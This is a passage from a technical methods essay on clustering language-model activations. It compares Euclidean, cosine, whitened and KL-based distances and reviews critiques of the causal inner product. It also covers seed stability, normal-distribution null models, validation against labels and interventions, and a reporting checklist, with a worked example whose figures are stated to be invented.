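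The strongest objection is that the perpendicular directions also appear where they shouldn't. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis and found words for joy perpendicular to words for sadness, although one would expect the two to be opposites. Random categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", gave similar plots, and so did output vectors that had never been trained. They were mainly criticizing the follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, in which Park et al. extended the approach to categories such as animals and mammals.

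Whitening explains much of why the cosines between concepts are near zero. If a vocabulary had no more words than the vectors have coordinates, whitening would place all the words equally far apart, as it does when there are too few activations. Real vocabularies are larger, but even random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016 in magnitude. The near-zero cosines are therefore weak evidence that training arranged the concepts that way.

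Park and colleagues can reply that related concepts were not perpendicular. The verb concepts formed a clear block, as did the language pairs. But some of the similarity among verb concepts may also be automatic, because several of them start from the same base words. Even if the vectors for "accept", "accepts" and "accepted" were random, perpendicular and equal in length, the difference from "accept" to "accepts" and the difference from "accept" to "accepted" would have a cosine of 0.5.

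The objection applies to whitened output vectors and doesn't carry over directly to distances between activations, where the covariance is not inverted. Other limits still apply to those distances. The method covers only concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, which leaves out sycophancy and truthfulness. It weights every vocabulary item equally, including tokens that almost never occur. Park and colleagues also study only the vector that feeds the softmax, leaving intermediate layers, where most clustering takes place, to future work.

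Evidence from other uses of whitened output vectors is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder learned meaningful features from Gemma 2-2B's output vectors only after whitening. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reaches similar conclusions about Gemma 2B with and without whitening.

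Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested whether the inner product helps to carry concept directions from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, they compared the real covariance with fake ones that had the same variances along random directions. Alignment with the real covariance beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, and alignment with the fake ones beat the rotation in 51.0%, so the real directions gave no advantage.

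This result is less damaging than it looks. Their method multiplies concept vectors by the inverse square root of the covariance, which suits output vectors. But they took their main concept vectors from activations, which in theory should be multiplied by the square root itself. They also added 0.1 to every variance, which would nearly cancel the whitening in any model whose output vectors have variances much smaller than 0.1.

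They also found that, in all 17 models, concept directions from activations leaned towards directions in which the output vectors vary little, although in four models the lean was no stronger than for random directions. Concept directions from output vectors leaned the other way in the four models where they checked. Park and colleagues' conversion predicts this kind of contrast because it multiplies an output direction by the inverse covariance.

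Park's group has since changed its approach. In Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, two activations are close if they lead to similar probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a small change δ in the activation, this is about

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(\gamma)\,\delta$$

where the covariance weights each word by the probability that the model gives it at λ. The earlier distance weighted all words equally. If the model is almost certain that the next word is "king", the scores of thousands of unlikely words hardly affect the KL divergence, but they contribute fully to the earlier distance. The weights change with the context, so no single matrix gives the right distance everywhere.

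K-means can use this divergence with a change only to its assignment step. The averaging step still works because the ordinary average of a cluster's activations minimises the total divergence from the centre's predictions to the members' predictions. But the clusters will group tokens by the model's next-token predictions. "Paris" at the end of a clause might share a cluster with "yesterday" because a comma is likely after both. Someone studying how the model represents Paris would need a different distance.

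### Preparing the data and choosing three distances

The first step is to write down the question before looking at the clusters. To show that a layer distinguishes legal from medical text, a researcher needs only one distance that separates them, but finding out which concepts the layer contains requires clusters that don't depend on an arbitrary choice. Settling the question beforehand also prevents the researcher from trying several distances and keeping the one with the most appealing clusters.

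The next step is to set aside the tokens at position 0, and any others with massive activations, before computing any mean or covariance. The final report can list these tokens as a separate group. Five statistics then describe the offset and spread of the remaining activations: the average cosine, the participation ratio, the top component's share of the variance, the rogue-dimension dominance and the share of the variance along the mean. The number of tokens per coordinate shows whether whitening is possible.

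These measurements suggest a main distance. The two alternatives should fail in different ways from the main one. Cosine and Euclidean distance on unit-length vectors are almost the same measure, so their agreement proves very little. Euclidean distance, cosine and whitened distance make a better set, as do standardised Euclidean distance, ranks, and cosine after removing the top components. The tokens, the number of clusters and, as far as possible, the algorithm should stay the same, because a change in any of them could be mistaken for an effect of the distance.

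### Separating the effect of distance from chance

K-means can give different partitions from different random starting points, called seeds. Running it with ten seeds for each distance gives 45 pairs of partitions within a distance and 100 pairs between any two distances. The average ARI within a distance shows how much partitions vary by chance alone, while the average between two distances also reflects the change of distance.

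Both averages should use single runs. If a researcher picks the best of ten runs before comparing distances but uses all the runs to compare seeds, the two figures aren't comparable. Ward's method has no random start, so a researcher can instead cluster random subsets of the tokens and compare the partitions on the tokens they share. This test is also worth running for k-means, since a partition can be stable across seeds and still change with a new sample of text.

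It is possible to correct for chance. When two partitions place the same number of pairs together, the ARI equals the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no lists that record whether each pair of tokens shares a cluster. Spearman's correction for unreliable measurements then applies. If the ARI between distances is R and the seed-to-seed ARIs are r₁ and r₂, the corrected agreement is

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{r_1\,r_2}}$$

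A value near 1 means chance alone explains the disagreement. The correction is rough when cluster sizes differ a lot from one distance to another.

High stability doesn't prove that clusters exist, because k-means will cut a long cloud of points across the middle every time, even if the cloud has no gaps. Researchers can test for this by drawing artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, one for each real token, and clustering them in the same way. The artificial data have the same offset, rogue dimensions and elongation, but no separate clumps. If their seed-to-seed ARI is as high as that of the real data, the stability comes from the shape of the cloud.

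The tightness of the clusters needs the same comparison. Cutting a normally distributed cloud of points in half across its longest direction removes 64% of the variance along that direction, so a 60% reduction in real activations would not be evidence of two groups.

A better score than the artificial data shows only that the activations aren't normally distributed. Yao and colleagues mention that models can represent the days of the week and the months as circles. A ring of activations with no gaps would differ clearly from a normal cloud, but any division of it into clusters would be arbitrary. We can look for a gap by projecting the members of two neighbouring clusters onto the line between their centres and checking whether fewer fall near the middle than on either side. The projection should use tokens that weren't used in the clustering, because k-means can create an apparent gap in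 the tokens it has divided.

### Checking clusters against labels and behaviour

Neither seeds nor artificial data can show what a cluster means. Human readers are a weak check, because people can find a theme in almost any list of words. When Shafran and colleagues had people and a language model describe their regions, both rarely used the option to answer that there was no pattern. Mixing in random sets of tokens would show how often readers find patterns where there are none.

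Labels from another source are stronger evidence, as long as the researcher didn't use them to choose the distance. The researcher can compare distances using the labels of half the documents, then report how well the clusters match the labels on the other half. The split should be by document because neighbouring tokens from one text are too similar to count as independent.

The other check is to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the cluster's name predicts. Shafran and colleagues do this by moving an activation x part of the way towards a centre μ:

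$$x'=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\mu$$

where α is between 0 and 1. If a cluster really stands for places in Germany, moving other activations towards its centre should make German place names or related words more likely.

The test needs two controls. One moves the same activation equally far towards the centre of an unrelated cluster, which shows how much any change of that size disturbs the output. The other moves it towards the centre of the most similar cluster found with another distance. If this has the same effect as moving it towards the original cluster's centre, the test supports the concept but gives no reason to prefer either distance.

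### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher groups 50,000 activations from a middle layer into 200 clusters. Euclidean distance is the main choice, and the researcher runs the clustering with ten seeds for each distance. The figures in this example are invented.

| Comparison | Average ARI | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same distance, different seeds | 0.80 | 1 |
| Euclidean and cosine | 0.35 | 0.44 |
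| Euclidean and whitened | 0.15 | 0.19 |

If all three distances have a seed-to-seed ARI of 0.80, as the correction assumes, chance explains only a small part of the disagreement, and the distance determines most of the partition. If the artificial data are clearly less stable, the researcher may conclude that these activations divide reproducibly under Euclidean distance. The figures don't support the claim that the layer contains these 200 concepts.

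Whitening can hide real clusters, so the low agreement with the whitened partition doesn't show that the Euclidean clusters are false. The stability of the whitened partitions can suggest whether this has happened. If their seed-to-seed ARI were only 0.20, the corrected agreement would be 0.15/√(0.80 × 0.20), or 0.38. This would mean that whitened distance found little reproducible structure to compare with the Euclidean clusters.

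The overall ARI can also be low even when many small clusters reappear in the other partitions, because the largest clusters dominate the score. The researcher should therefore find each Euclidean cluster's best match in the other partitions. The overlap is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of tokens in at least one of the two clusters. If a Euclidean cluster of 120 tokens for German places shares 100 tokens with a cosine cluster of 110, the overlap is 100/130, or 0.77.

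| Euclidean cluster | Tokens | Overlap, other seeds | Overlap, cosine | Overlap, whitened | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German places | 120 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.61 | Keep as a candidate concept |
| Sums of money | 300 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.08 | Keep if labels or an intervention support it |
| Common verbs | 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.05 | Report as specific to Euclidean distance |
| Assorted adjectives | 400 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Drop |

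The cluster of German places changes little with the distance, so the researcher can name it without specifying a distance once labels or an intervention confirm the name. The cluster of sums of money deserves a further test, because whitening might have broken it up by shrinking the direction that sets it apart. The cluster of common verbs is stable but appears with only one distance. A rogue dimension that tracks word frequency could produce it, and repeating the clustering without the highest-variance coordinate would show whether it did. The cluster of adjectives disappears when the seed changes.

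A cut-off for the overlap, such as 0.6, is a convention, and the researcher should fix it before reading the tokens. A cluster can fall below the cut-off just because the other distance divides it more finely. If cosine splits a cluster of German places into two equal-sized clusters, one of cities and one of rivers, the best overlap is 0.5, although every token still has only German places around it. The concept holds under both distances, and only its level of detail depends on which one is used. The researcher can detect such a split by checking whether a few clusters of the other partition add up to the original one.

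### From the question and the geometry to a distance

The table below gives a defensible starting point for common cases. Its 1% threshold for a dominant coordinate is the one Parupudi used for sentence vectors, so it is only a warning level for clusters of tokens. In the rows about whitening, K is the number of clusters and d is the number of coordinates.

| Question | Measured geometry | Main distance | Compare with |
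|---|---|---|---|
| Which tokens group together? | Small offset, no coordinate above 1% of the variance | Cosine | Euclidean, standardised Euclidean |
| Which tokens group together? | Large offset, no coordinate above 1% | Cosine after centring | Raw cosine, standardised Euclidean |
| Which tokens group together? | One or a few coordinates dominate | Standardised Euclidean | Ranks, cosine after removing top components |
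| Which tokens group together? | Large top component, no dominant coordinate | Cosine after removing top components | Euclidean, whitened with shrinkage |
| What are the few broad categories? | Hundreds of coordinates | Euclidean on the leading components | Cosine, the same components whitened |
| What are the hundreds of fine concepts? | K close to d or above it, at least 10d tokens | Whitened with shrinkage | Standardised Euclidean, cosine |
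| Any question | No more than d + 1 tokens | Any except fully whitened | Two others that don't need an inverse covariance |
| Do groups with known labels differ? | Enough tokens to estimate the covariance within groups | Whitened with the within-group covariance, scored on new tokens | A linear classifier, cosine |
| Which contexts lead to similar next words? | Vectors that feed the softmax | KL divergence between predictions | The causal distance, cosine |
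| Is one group nearer to a second than to a third? | Any | None alone; accept an order that holds under all three | Labels or an intervention |

When clusters seem to have very different shapes and the sample is very large, a mixture model with a separate covariance for each cluster can replace a single distance.

### What to report

Yao and colleagues ask that readers be able to recover a study's geometric choices from its stated claim, without having to reconstruct them from the code. For a clustering of activations, that requires:

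- the model, the layer and the exact place where the researcher read the vectors, including whether it was before or after rescaling
- the source of the text, the number of tokens and coordinates, and which tokens the researcher left out
- the average cosine, participation ratio, top component's share and rogue-dimension dominance, all for the tokens that went into the clustering
- every correction in the order of its use, with the sample that supplied the mean and covariance and any shrinkage constant
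- the distance, the algorithm, the software function and the number of clusters, with the reason for each choice
- the number of seeds or subsamples, and the average ARI within each distance and between each pair of distances
- the same stability and tightness scores for normally distributed data with the same mean and covariance
- the overlap of each named cluster with its best match under the other distances
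- the result of the check against held-out labels or of the intervention, with its controls
- the distances that the researcher tried and abandoned
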